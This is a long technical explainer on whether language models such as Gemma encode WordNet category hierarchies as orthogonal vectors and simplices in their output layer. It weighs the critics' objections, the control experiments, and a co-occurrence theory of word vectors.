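The threshold removes most of the narrow categories. Under *animal*, only 14 categories remain, among them *bird*, *reptile*, *carnivore* and *odd-toed ungulate*. *Dog* doesn't have its own category vector and appears in the experiment only as a word inside *mammal*. Words with several meanings, such as *board*, cause some noise because Gemma's output layer has only one vector for each token.

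Park and colleagues fitted each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for finding the direction that best separates a group from everything else. Their variant starts from the average vector of the category's words and gives less weight to directions in which those words vary more. For example, if the vectors for animal words all had nearly the same first number but widely scattered second numbers, the fitted vector would rely mostly on the first. The plain average also worked, but the words scattered more widely around the expected values.

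The smallest categories had only 35 words, each represented by a vector with 2,048 dimensions. Describing how vectors vary in that many dimensions takes about 2.1 million numbers, far more than 35 words can determine, so the researchers used shrinkage, a method that pulls a poorly determined estimate towards a simpler one. With so few words and so many dimensions, a direction can easily fit the training words by chance, so they fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%.

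### Held-out words

A word's score is the dot product of its vector with the category's vector, divided by the squared length of the category's vector, so the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. In Gemma 2B, held-out members of most noun categories scored near 1 and random words scored near 0. The results were similar for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3 8B, a larger model from Meta.

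Of these results, only the one for held-out members is strong evidence. The formula for the vector's length makes the training words average 1. Whitening subtracts the mean of the whole vocabulary, so the average score of all words is zero on any vector, and random words therefore average about 0. The spread of the random words is still informative, since a wide spread would make members and non-members harder to tell apart. The procedure does not force held-out members to score 1, and when Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out scores fell to about 0.

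The check is probably easier to pass than it looks, though. Park and colleagues describe splitting each category's words after adding the plurals and capitalised forms, so *dog* could be held out while *dogs*, *Dog* and *Dogs* were all in the training set. If a noun has all four forms and the split is random, a held-out form would have at least one of the others in training about 97% of the time. The vectors for *dog* and *dogs* are likely to be close, so a high score for *dog* may partly reflect its similarity to other forms of the same word. Splitting by noun instead of by form would remove this doubt, but shuffling doesn't, because it separates *dog* from *dogs* as well as from *cat*.

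Even with that reservation, a direction fitted to some animals mostly fits other animals too. This supports what the first section called a claim about arrangement, that membership in many WordNet categories corresponds to a direction among Gemma's output vectors. It provides little evidence about plausibility, because people created the categories before the experiment began.

### Distances and right angles

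Park and colleagues next asked whether categories that are close in WordNet have similar vectors. They compared a chart of WordNet distances, counted in links, with a chart of the cosine similarities between vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The patterns are visibly similar. For instance, *mammal* and *bird* have similar vectors.

Some of this similarity is automatic. The words in *mammal* are also in *animal*, so the two vectors are fitted to overlapping data and would resemble each other whatever the words meant. Similarity between siblings, such as *mammal* and *bird*, is more informative because siblings mostly contain different words. Park and colleagues expected siblings to be similar because both vectors contain the animal vector, but a shared component doesn't guarantee similarity. For example, (2, 2) and (2, −2) both contain (2, 0) but are at right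 angles. The similarity of siblings is therefore better read as a finding about Gemma than as a consequence of the theorem.

The main prediction was that a parent category's vector would be at a right angle to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. The cosine between the two was close to 0 across the noun and verb hierarchies, and for nouns this held in both models. Successive steps down the hierarchy, such as organism to animal and animal to mammal, were also nearly at right angles, as predicted. High-dimensional vectors are often nearly at right angles by chance, so Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with random parents and with shuffled vectors, controls that the next section examines. Nava and Wyart found approximately the same right angles in a model built only from counts of which words occur together.

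The right angles also disappear without whitening. When Park and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors but didn't whiten them, the cosines were no longer close to 0. The original coordinates may obscure a real structure. In support of this interpretation, *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on unwhitened unembedding vectors found no coherent features. Alternatively, whitening may create some of the right angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) suggests stating the inner product as part of any such claim. The result would then be that WordNet's hierarchy appears as right angles in Gemma's output layer under the whitened inner product.

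### The steering table

The definition is about changing predictions. To test it, Park and colleagues added the vector for a contrast between two parent categories, scaled to a standard length, and calculated how the log odds between pairs of words changed. Some pairs came from the two parents (a plant word and an animal word) and others from two children (a mammal word and a reptile word). The table gives the average change and the standard deviation across all pairs.

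| Contrast added | Change between the parents | Child contrast | Change between the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 in the log odds multiplies the odds of an animal word relative to a plant word by about 170. The average change of −0.06 for mammals and reptiles multiplies the odds by 0.94, so they barely change.

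The definition requires the odds between *every* mammal and *every* reptile to stay the same. On average they do, but the standard deviations show that the odds change for many individual pairs. A pair one standard deviation from the average has its odds multiplied or divided by more than three. This is modest compared with a factor of 170, and it fits the expectation that real vectors only approximate the ideal.

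A bigger limitation is that no text was involved. Before the addition, the log odds between two words are ℓ(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). Afterwards they are (ℓ(x) + v) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)). The difference is v · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), which doesn't include the activation, so the change is the same for every context, as Park and colleagues point out. One could compute the whole table from the unembedding vectors without running Gemma on any text.

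The table therefore restates the geometry in different units. The changes between parents are large because the vectors separate the words they were fitted to separate, and for this table Park and colleagues fitted them on all the words, with none held out. The small changes between children reflect the right angles. The table adds nothing about Gemma's behaviour beyond what the angles already show, and it is not independent evidence for them.

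Park, Choe and Veitch did apply a vector to a real context. Llama 2's most likely next word after "Long live the" was *king*. As they added more of a male-to-female vector, *queen* became the most likely word in the whole vocabulary, and *king* dropped out of the top five. This is only one example, and it tests a contrast without subcategories, but it does show what the model would write next.

The odds between chosen pairs of words can also stay fixed while probability moves to unrelated words. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), three of the four researchers behind the WordNet experiment criticise their own earlier measure for this reason. They steered Gemma 3 4B from plain verbs to third-person verbs on a sentence ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", aiming to move probability from *maintain* to *maintains*. Simply adding the vector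 eventually promoted the third-person forms, but along the way a good deal of probability went to unrelated words such as *to*. Comparing only *maintain* with *maintains* would have missed this.

Their remedy, dual steering, moves the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by each word's current probability, in a straight line instead of the activation. The activation then follows a curved path, and each step depends on the context. In their tests, this changed the probabilities of unrelated words less than adding a fixed vector did, although the fixed vector sometimes did well, particularly when nearly all the probability was already on the word pairs in question. They tested contrasts such as English to French rather than parent and child categories. Still, the result suggests that adding a fixed animal vector is an imperfect way to make a model talk about animals, even in the layer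 where the theory is exact.

### How far the result reaches

Park and colleagues' theory covers only the last step of the model's computation and doesn't address how earlier layers produce the final activation. Their whitening step uses the unembedding vectors, so it has no direct counterpart in the middle of the network. They list the geometry of internal layers as an open question.

The vocabulary is also limited, because the analysis includes a word only if Gemma has a single token for it, preceded by a space. This excludes long or rare names that Gemma splits into pieces, which are common in the lower branches of a zoological taxonomy. Even for familiar categories such as *mammal*, *bird* and *fish*, Park and colleagues made their pictures using word lists generated by ChatGPT-4, because WordNet's own divisions of *animal* were too unintuitive.

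Within these limits, the result has an advantage over the BERT clusters, because a direction in the output layer that separates animal words from other words can affect predictions whenever an activation has a component along it. The output vectors alone aren't enough to determine how often Gemma's activations have such a component, or whether earlier layers put it there as a general signal for "animal".

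### Language families

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to another human taxonomy, the language families used by linguists. They tested three models (Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and LLaMA-3 8B) on four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). They estimated a vector for each of the 28 pairs of languages by averaging the differences between translated words, using only words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. For the hierarchy, they collected sets of words for each language and each family and whitened the vectors as Park and colleagues had done.

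In all three models, the languages of a family formed a shape resembling a simplex. For example, the four Germanic languages formed a tetrahedron roughly at right angles to the vector for "Germanic", as the theory predicts for siblings and their parent. Languages with more similar vocabulary or spelling were closer together within the shape, which the theory allows but does not require.

Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in a high-dimensional space can produce right angles by itself, so they give more weight to the exceptions. When they compared the vectors for different language pairs, those with no language in common were usually nearly at right angles, and the exceptions tended to follow known similarities between languages. These exceptions are better evidence than the right angles, since there is no reason to expect whitening alone to produce exceptions that match linguistics.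 The tetrahedra are weaker evidence, because almost any four points in thousands of dimensions form one. It would be useful to test whether a mixed family, such as English and Dutch with Spanish and Italian, gives the same shape.

The models' vectors may also reflect the words, endings and spelling conventions that related languages share, without grouping languages by descent as linguists do. For instance, vectors for contrasts involving German overlapped with the one for capitalisation, presumably because German capitalises its nouns.

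Marinov and colleagues also added the vectors for pairs of languages to activations. The log odds between translated words shifted in the expected direction, roughly in proportion to the amount added. But this gave only limited control over the text the models then generated, and that control depended heavily on the context and on how the models split words into tokens.

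## Do invented categories produce the same geometry?

The right angles and simplices in Gemma's output layer are evidence about Gemma only if meaningless word lists give a different result. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and four colleagues say the result is the same, and call both findings "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

The dispute began in 2024, when these critics tested the first version of the WordNet paper. One of the paper's researchers agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and a second version added three controls in response. The published version of February 2025 kept them. The critics still raised their objection at the ICLR conference that April.

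### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

The critics ran the original code on word lists from ChatGPT. One set covered six emotions, with words such as *mirth* and *bliss* under joy and *anguish* under sadness. In their plots, joy and sadness were nearly at right angles, which made them look unrelated. The critics had expected opposites to point in opposite directions, and they worried that if they didn't, it would be impossible to steer a model in both directions.

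This example is weaker than it looks, because the theory doesn't predict that joy and sadness point in opposite directions. They are siblings under *emotion*, and a text that ends "she was overcome with" makes words for both more likely. Suppose joy is (2, 2) and sadness is (2, −2), the vectors from the previous section that share a component but are at right angles. Adding joy minus sadness, (0, 4), still favours joy over sadness, and subtracting it favours sadness.

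The nonsense categories are harder to dismiss. The critics used ChatGPT to make five lists of about a hundred unrelated objects each. One list began with *toaster*, *penguin*, *jelly*, *cactus* and *submarine*. The lists produced right angles and simplices much like those for animals. ChatGPT is a poor source of random words, and nearly everything it listed was a concrete object. But a reader who drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, though their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals.

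The critics also kept the animal lists but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, as in a model before training. The plots again showed right angles and simplices. Random vectors contain nothing learned from text, so these shapes can't reflect knowledge of animals. The critics plotted only a few categories and did not repeat the measurements across WordNet, but a few cases are enough to show that the shapes can arise without meaning.

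### Why right angles are so common

The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages 0 and has a typical size of 1/√n. In two dimensions that is 0.71, so all angles are common. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions it is 0.022, and about 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. The critics therefore suggest that a nearly right angle counts as evidence only if its cosine is clearly closer to 0 than is typical for random directions.

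A trained model's vectors aren't random. They may share a few strong directions, which keeps many of the angles between them well away from 90 degrees. Whitening evens out those directions. In a model with no more tokens than dimensions, it could put all the tokens at right angles to one another. Gemma has 256,000 tokens, far too many for that, but whitening still fixes the average over all pairs of tokens:

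average of (g(x) · g(y))² = n = 2,048.

This follows from the definition of whitening, which also makes the average squared length of a token's vector equal to n. If the vectors are about equally long, the root-mean-square cosine must therefore be 1/√n, or 0.022, the same as for random vectors, regardless of how the model was trained.

Training can change which pairs of words have cosines further from zero. *Dog* and *cat* could have a cosine of 0.3 if other pairs were slightly closer to zero. We would therefore expect two categories to be at right angles by default, so a large cosine between categories that share no words needs an explanation.

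Random points form simplices just as easily, because in 2,048 dimensions they almost never fall on one line or in one plane. Park and colleagues note that their general definition of a polytope, the wider family of shapes that includes simplices, allows unnatural categories, such as one made up of *dog*, *sandwich* and *running*.

Their theory also makes a more demanding prediction, that the words in each category cluster at that category's corner of the shape. But words used to fit a category's vector tend to cluster there whatever they mean. If a hundred word vectors have equal length and are at right angles to one another, each has the same dot product with their average, because its dot product with each of the others is zero. *Toaster* and *penguin* will therefore land at the same corner if a researcher puts them in the same list. Testing whether a corner corresponds to a real category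 requires words that were left out of the fitting.

### Bleggs and rubes

The right angle between a parent vector and the step from parent to child depends on nesting, meaning that every word in the child's list is also in the parent's. High dimensionality alone doesn't explain the angle. The step is calculated by subtracting the parent vector from the child vector, so the step and the parent vector are not independent random directions.

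The critics illustrate this with a model that has six tokens, *a* to *f*, and six dimensions. Suppose that whitening has put the six vectors at right angles and that each has length 1. Call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and the other three "rubes". Then divide the bleggs into a "lant" (*a*), a "nant" (*b*) and a "blip" (*c*). None of these words means anything. If each category's vector is the average of its members, then

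- blegg = (a + b + c) / 3 and lant = a;
- blegg · lant = 1/3;
- blegg · blegg = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3.

So blegg · (lant − blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, which means the two vectors are at right angles, as the theory predicts for *animal* and *mammal*. The difference between the lant and nant vectors is also at right angles to the blegg vector, as the theory predicts for siblings.

The critics' own working uses the plain sum, a + b + c, instead of the average. The parent relation then fails, because the result is 1 − 3 = −2. Using the average repairs the example, and the average is also the vector that satisfies Park and colleagues' rule for length. (Whitening first subtracts the mean of all six tokens, which widens the angles between them to about 102 degrees. This lowers both dot products above by the same amount, so the difference is still zero.)

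The same thing happens with lists of any size. Let the parent have N tokens and the child M of those N, all at right angles and of length 1. Then

child · parent = M × (1/M) × (1/N) = 1/N,

parent · parent = N × (1/N)² = 1/N.

The two are equal, so the parent is at right angles to the step from parent to child. M cancels out, and the result doesn't depend on what the words mean. If we add a grandparent that contains all the parent's tokens, successive steps, such as organism to animal and animal to mammal, are also at right angles.

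Park and colleagues give nearly the same derivation in an appendix, using random vectors. Their example of a child category contains *dog*, *sandwich* and *running*, and its parent also contains *France*, *scientist* and *diamond*. They didn't fit their vectors by plain averaging, but they say their method gives similar results. Their shuffled control is consistent with the derivation. When they randomly reassigned Gemma's vectors to words and kept the full WordNet lists, the cosine between each parent and the step to its child was still near zero.

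With full lists, the right angles look the same whether *mammal* contains mammals or an arbitrary set of words, so much of the objection is correct. Park and colleagues point out that nested lists count as a hierarchy under their formal definition, but say they are mainly interested in natural hierarchies of meaning. To find evidence of those, they needed a test that nested lists of random words would fail.

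### The random-parent control

One of the new controls replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine was then far from zero, which Park and colleagues took as evidence that the right angles are not merely a by-product of high-dimensional space.

But unrelated random vectors would give the same result. Let the child's vector c and the random parent's vector p be at right angles, each with length 1. Then

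(c − p) · p = 0 − 1 = −1.

The length of c − p is √2, so the cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The result is strongly negative because the calculation subtracts the parent and then compares it with what is left. If the vectors have different lengths, the cosine is −|p| / √(|c|² + |p|²). For a child vector twice as long as the parent vector, this is about −0.45.

The control therefore refutes only the simplest version of the objection, that high dimensions alone would make this cosine zero. It does not rule out nesting as the cause, because a nonsense category would also have a cosine near zero with the list that contains it and a strongly negative cosine with a random list. Comparing the two cosines therefore does not show whether the categories have meaning.

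### Breaking the nesting

A better control estimates each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words. *Dog* might be in the sample for *mammal* but not in the sample for *animal*, so the child's list is no longer fully inside the parent's. With these samples, Park and colleagues found that the cosine fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed near zero for the real ones.

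A calculation with tokens at right angles reproduces a drop of this size. Take a parent with 200 words and a child with 50 of them. The samples contain 140 and 35 words, and on average 24.5 of the child's 35 are also in the parent's sample. The averages then have these dot products:

- child · parent = 24.5 / (35 × 140) = 0.0050;
- parent · parent = 1/140 = 0.0071.

The difference is −0.0021. Dividing it by the lengths of the parent (0.085) and the step to the child (0.160) gives a cosine of about −0.16. The drop depends on how much of the parent the child fills.

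| Words in parent | Words in child | Cosine with full lists | Cosine with separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 200 | 50 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 | −0.07 |

A cosine of −0.2 is about nine times the typical magnitude for random directions, so chance does not explain the gap between shuffled and real vectors. Something in the real vectors compensates for the missing words.

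The most likely explanation is that words in the same category resemble one another. Suppose any two words in the parent category have a cosine of 0.1 instead of 0 because they all share one component. That component remains in the average of any large sample, so it hardly matters which 70% the researcher draws. In the example with 200 and 50 words, the cosine would then be about −0.04 instead of −0.16, so even a weak resemblance is enough to bring the result close to zero.

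Some of the resemblance probably comes from plurals and capitalised forms, as in the held-out test. When *dog* is missing from the sample for *animal*, the sample will often still contain *dogs* or *Dog*.

The 70% control therefore mainly detects that the words in a category have something in common. Invented lists fail the test, which answers the objection that the result is trivial. But the control is weaker evidence that the right angles themselves encode a hierarchy. In the calculation above, the cosine would be close to zero for any 50 words from the parent, even if they had no special relation to one another.

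### What disappears when the vectors are shuffled

The similarity between sibling categories such as *mammal* and *bird* doesn't depend on nesting. Park and colleagues found that shuffling removed this similarity, leaving the siblings' vectors nearly at right angles.

Parents and children, by contrast, remained similar after shuffling, because their word lists still overlapped. If the token vectors are at right angles, the cosine between the average of a child's M words and the average of its parent's N words is √(M/N). So a child with 50 of its parent's 200 words would have a cosine of 0.5 with the parent, even if all 200 words were chosen at random.

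The size of the simplices may also be informative, which would explain what the reader with the random tokens noticed. The vectors for a hundred unrelated words mostly cancel out when averaged, so their average is short. If every pair of vectors instead has a cosine of 0.1, the average is about 3.3 times as long. Animals and random tokens can therefore both form a simplex, but the corners of the animal simplex should be farther from the centre.

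Shuffling lowered the scores for held-out words from near 1 to near 0, which is the most direct evidence of a shared component. The table lists this result alongside the others.

| Measurement | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors or invented lists |
|---|---|---|
| Categories form a simplex | Yes | Yes |
| Cosine of parent with step to child, full lists | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same cosine, separate 70% samples | Near 0 | About −0.2 |
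| Parent and child vectors are similar | Yes | Yes |
| Sibling vectors are similar | Yes | No |
| Score of held-out members | Near 1 | Near 0 |

The critics are right about the simplices and about the right angles with full lists. Both fail to distinguish real categories from invented ones, so they shouldn't count as evidence that Gemma has a hierarchy like WordNet's. But the sibling similarities, the held-out scores and the 70% result are not "trivially true", because they disappear when the vectors are no longer matched to the words. One critic called the new shuffled controls much better but remained concerned about what the geometry implies for steering.

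The surviving results show that related words share components in Gemma's output layer across many WordNet categories. They are less clear about levels within a category. Shuffling across the whole vocabulary removes both what animals have in common and what distinguishes mammals from other animals. A model that grouped all animals together but made no distinction among them could still pass several of the tests. For instance, two random halves of the animal list would have similar vectors, and held-out animals would score well on either vector.

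The rough match between vector similarities and WordNet distances provides some evidence of finer structure. A more direct control would shuffle vectors only among the animals. *Dog* might then receive the vector for *trout*, but never the one for *sofa*. The animal words would keep their shared component, while *mammal* would become an arbitrary subset of them. If held-out mammals scored higher than held-out birds and fish on the real mammal vector, and this advantage disappeared after the shuffle, that would show that Gemma's output vectors distinguish mammals from other animals.

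## A hierarchy predicted from word co-occurrence alone

The components that related words such as "dog" and "trout" share in Gemma must come from its training text, because the model was not given explicit categories. Nava and Wyart trace these components to the tendency of words that are close together in WordNet to also appear near each other in text. They prove that this tendency is enough to arrange word vectors in a hierarchy, and they predict which distinctions should be strongest.

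### How often related words appear together

Nava and Wyart counted how often words occur together in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. They first removed every word that WordNet doesn't list as a noun. They then counted two words as occurring together if they were at most 16 places apart in the same article, and gave closer pairs more weight.

Common words meet often by chance, so the raw counts need a correction. Let P(i) be the share of word i in the counts and P(i, j) the share of the pair. If words were scattered independently, the pair's share would be P(i)P(j). The normalised co-occurrence is

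M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [½ (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))].

It ranges from −2 to 2, with 0 for a pair that occurs as often as chance predicts and 1 for a pair that occurs three times as often.

The theory assumes that M depends only on the number of links between two words in the trimmed WordNet tree. To check this, Nava and Wyart sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from 0 to 6 links. The average fell by about 70% with each link, close to the curve

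f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 · d).

The last column of the table converts the curve back into a ratio to chance.

| Links apart | Example | f | Times as often as chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird and bird | 1.967 | 120 |
| 1 | bird and animal | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird and fish | 0.166 | 1.18 |
| 3 | bird and plant | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird and tree | 0.014 | 1.01 |

The first row is high because a word that appears once in an article tends to appear again soon. Beyond two links, the excess over chance is tiny. The values in the table are averages, and the theory doesn't account for how far individual pairs depart from them.

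M fell with distance even when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose nearest common ancestor was at the same depth. They made this comparison because close pairs tend to share a more specific ancestor, which alone might have explained the effect of distance.

### From counts to vectors

Word2vec, a method that Google researchers published in 2013, gives each word a single fixed vector, learned only from which words appear near each other. It has no layers that process a sentence. According to Nava and Wyart, Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the dot product of two trained vectors approximates the logarithm of how often the two words co-occur relative to chance, minus a constant. In a simplified version of the training, the dot products approximate M instead.

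Training word2vec therefore amounts to factorising a table of co-occurrences, which means finding vectors whose dot products reproduce the table as closely as the number of dimensions allows. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski, Nava, Wyart and colleagues, 2026) uses the same result to explain why models arrange the months in a circle.

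The best vectors come from the eigenvectors of the table. An eigenvector is a list with one number per word that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which the list grows or shrinks. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so a larger eigenvalue gives larger coordinates overall. Limiting the number of dimensions removes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues first.

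### Two theorems about trees

Nava and Wyart work with a tree in which every word above the bottom level has two children. In their first theorem, they prove that one can choose the eigenvectors so that each has one of two forms. Some give the same number to all words at the same depth. Each of the others gives opposite numbers to the two halves of a single branch and zero to every word outside that branch.

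This is because *bird* and *fish* are equally far from *animal*, *plant* and every other word in the tree, so in a pattern that assigns 1 to *bird* and −1 to *fish*, their effects on any other word cancel.

The second theorem orders the patterns by eigenvalue. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue gives every word a positive number, so it separates no branches. Among the patterns that do separate branches, the leading eigenvalue for a branch with more levels below it is at least as large as for a branch with fewer. Broad distinctions such as plant versus animal therefore come before fine ones such as bird versus fish. This order holds because the table for a taller branch contains the table for a shorter one as a corner, and enlarging a symmetric table in this way can't lower its largest eigenvalue.

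This order requires only that co-occurrence depend on distance. Because co-occurrence *falls* with distance, *animal*, *bird* and *fish* are also guaranteed to end up on the same side of the plant–animal split. Both results extend to trees with more than two children per word, provided that all words at the same depth have the same number of children. WordNet is much less regular, so the theory describes it only approximately.

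### Seven organisms

The smallest useful example has *organism* at the top, *plant* and *animal* below it, and *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish* at the bottom. All the numbers in the table come from Nava and Wyart's fitted curve.

For the split between *bird* and *fish*, give *bird* 1, *fish* −1 and the other words 0. Multiplying by the row for *bird* gives

f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80.

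The row for *fish* gives −1.80, and every other row gives 0; for example, the row for *animal* is f(1) − f(1). The pattern is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.80. The same calculation holds for *flower* and *tree*.

For the split between plants and animals, give *animal* 1, *bird* and *fish* 0.867 each, the three plant words the matching negative numbers, and *organism* 0. The row for *animal* is

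1.967 + 2(0.867 × 0.572) − 0.166 − 2(0.867 × 0.048) = 2.71.

The row for *bird* is

(0.867 × 1.967) + (0.867 × 0.166) + 0.572 − 0.048 − 2(0.867 × 0.014) = 2.35,

which is 2.71 times 0.867. Both rows grow by the same factor, so the eigenvalue is 2.71. The full set is as follows.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words positive | 3.47 |
| Animal, bird and fish against plant, flower and tree | 2.71 |
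| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Organism against the four words at the bottom | 1.73 |
| Animal, flower and tree against plant, bird and fish | 1.20 |
| Plant and animal against the other five | 1.06 |

Every eigenvalue includes 1.967 from repeats of the same word. Subtracting that leaves 0.74 for the plant–animal split and −0.17 for the bird–fish split. Words on the same side of the plant–animal split occur together, which raises its eigenvalue. *Bird* and *fish* also occur together, which pulls their vectors closer and lowers the eigenvalue of the split between them.

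In real data, departures from the averages can blend patterns whose eigenvalues are close, but they leave a pattern roughly intact if its eigenvalue is far from the others. The eigenvalue for the plant–animal split is 0.91 above the next one, so this split should be easy to recognise. The bird–fish and flower–tree splits have equal eigenvalues, only 0.07 above that of a pattern based on depth, so real vectors are likely to mix all three.

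### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

Nava and Wyart started from 17,566 nouns that are single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. They assigned each word one meaning and dropped the synsets for which no word was a clear choice, which left 11,735. They computed the word2vec vectors directly from the Wikipedia co-occurrence table instead of training word2vec, and used 2,048 dimensions to match Gemma. The word2vec results therefore test whether real co-occurrence counts follow the tree closely enough, not the training procedure.

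In the organism example, both sets of vectors showed the predicted patterns. The first pattern gave all the words the same sign, the second separated plants from animals, and later ones made finer distinctions.

For a broader test, they sampled trees of 15 words, with two children for each word and three levels below the top. Only 21 words in the trimmed WordNet have enough descendants to head such a tree. For each, they drew up to 5,000 trees and compared the first k eigenvectors predicted by the fitted curve with the first k found in the real vectors:

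g(k) = (1/k) × the sum of the squared dot products between the two sets.

The score is 1 when the two sets span the same space. For k random directions it averages k/15, so three random directions would score 0.2 on average. Comparing whole sets avoids lowering the score when vectors mix patterns with nearly equal eigenvalues.

The word2vec and Gemma vectors both scored well above a baseline in which Nava and Wyart shuffled the vectors across the whole vocabulary. In a stricter baseline, they shuffled each tree's 15 vectors only among the positions in that tree. A tree of organisms then keeps its organism vectors but has them in different positions, which is close to the control missing from Park and colleagues' experiment. The real vectors again scored higher. Gemma's output vectors therefore reflect where words belong within a category as well as what the category's words have in common.

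However, the score combines all levels of each tree, and the broadest split may account for much of it. The number of trees also overstates the evidence, since thousands of trees under *organism* reuse many of the same words. When Nava and Wyart used seven-word trees, 144 words could be at the top of one, and most but not all of these beat the stricter baseline.

The result also held with a different formula for the fall-off and with Gemma vectors that were centred but not whitened. Park and colleagues' right angles disappear without whitening, so the order of the splits depends less on the analyst's choice of coordinates than those angles do.

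Most of this evidence concerns the output layer. Nava and Wyart also tested activations from the middle layers of Gemma and Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, using one capitalised word such as "Animal" as the only input. The match was still above the baselines but much weaker than at the output layer. Models rarely receive a single word without a sentence, so the unusual input may partly explain the weaker match.

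### The right angles without a language model

Nava and Wyart also looked for Park and colleagues' right angles in vectors built from the fitted curve and the WordNet tree, without using Gemma. They estimated each category's vector from a separate 70% of its words and found cosines near zero between parent vectors and the steps to their children. Shuffling the vectors moved the cosines away from zero, as it had in Gemma. The shuffling test is more informative than the test with random parents, which meaningless categories would also pass.

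The cosines can be very close to zero, as the seven-word tree shows. If each category's vector is the average of all its words, the cosine between *organism* and the step from *organism* to *animal* is −0.02, and the cosine between *animal* and the step from *animal* to *bird* is −0.04. Nesting alone explains much of this closeness to zero, because the averages use the full word lists. But the small differences from zero agree with Nava and Wyart's point that the angles in their model are close to 90 degrees, never exactly 90.

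These artificial vectors take only two numbers from real text, the height of the curve and its rate of decline. Everything else comes from WordNet. The test therefore shows that vectors will pass Park and colleagues' check if their similarity falls with WordNet distance at about the rate found in Wikipedia, but not that the actual counts, which are irregular, would pass. The overlap tests on word2vec do use the actual counts, but they measure the order of the splits and not the right angles.

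### Origin and use

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry "need not reflect a hierarchy-specific functional mechanism". Park and colleagues had derived the 90-degree angles from what a concept vector ought to do. If vectors built from a co-occurrence curve have nearly the same angles, the angles alone are not evidence that training gave Gemma a special mechanism for handling categories.

Their explanation also accounts for the match with WordNet. People mention birds alongside animals and fish when they write, and put the three close together when they compile a taxonomy. Human habits would then shape both the model's vectors and the taxonomy, so the two could match even if the model never used its vectors to reason about categories.

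The model may still use the arrangement. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful for function but "is not driven by it". The theorems support this for word2vec, given the assumption about distance. For Gemma, however, the evidence is a resemblance between two sets of vectors, and co-occurrence is useful to a model trained to predict text. If *animal* makes *bird* more likely to follow, a vector that reflects this helps with that prediction.

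Karkada and colleagues see no conflict between a structure arising from word statistics and a model using it to compute. They cite work in which models use the circular arrangement of months for sums such as "five months after November", and another curved arrangement to decide where to break a line of text. These cases concern time and position, not categories, but they show that we can't conclude a model ignores a structure just because co-occurrence produced it.

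The same study suggests that words such as *dog* and *cat* need not appear near each other to have similar vectors. Karkada and colleagues erased all co-occurrences between months from a table of 25,000 words and recomputed the vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the correct order because other seasonal words carried the information. For example, *ski* tends to appear near *December* and *beach* near *August*. The hierarchy of animals may be equally robust, since words such as *fur*, *vet* and *nest* could provide similar information. Erasing the co-occurrences within a WordNet branch would test whether its hierarchy depends on co-occurrences among its own members or with the rest of the vocabulary.

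The theory also does not account for ambiguity, because it gives every word one meaning and one position, whereas a language model's activations change with the sentence. It does not explain how training a transformer, the kind of network behind Gemma, leads to vectors like those of word2vec. In *Latent Taxonomies*, further training on suitable text gave OLMo 2 a new tree. This result supports a causal role for text in general, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of word-pair counts.

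### Broad distinctions come first in training

Nava and Wyart's order ranks distinctions by their size in the finished vectors. An older theory predicts that a network learns distinctions in a similar order. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) developed it in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* to explain why children generally learn broad categories before narrow ones. They studied a simple network that receives an item, such as a canary, and must name its properties, such as "can fly". The network has two layers of adjustable weights and only multiplies and adds.

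The network learns each distinction at a speed set by its singular value, which measures how much of the data that distinction explains. Starting from a small strength ε, a distinction with singular value s takes about

t = (τ / s) · ln(s / ε)

to learn, where τ sets the unit of time. Suppose that a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow, that the two animals move, that the two plants have roots, and that each item also has one property of its own. The animal–plant distinction then has a singular value of 1.73 and the canary–salmon distinction one of 1. With ε at 0.001, the network learns the first at about 4.3τ and the second at about 6.9τ. Broad distinctions have larger singular values because more properties depend on them.

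This order requires more than one layer of weights. Saxe and colleagues show that in a network with a single layer, all distinctions approach their final strength at the same rate. With two layers, the strength of each distinction stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly, so the network seems to learn in stages.

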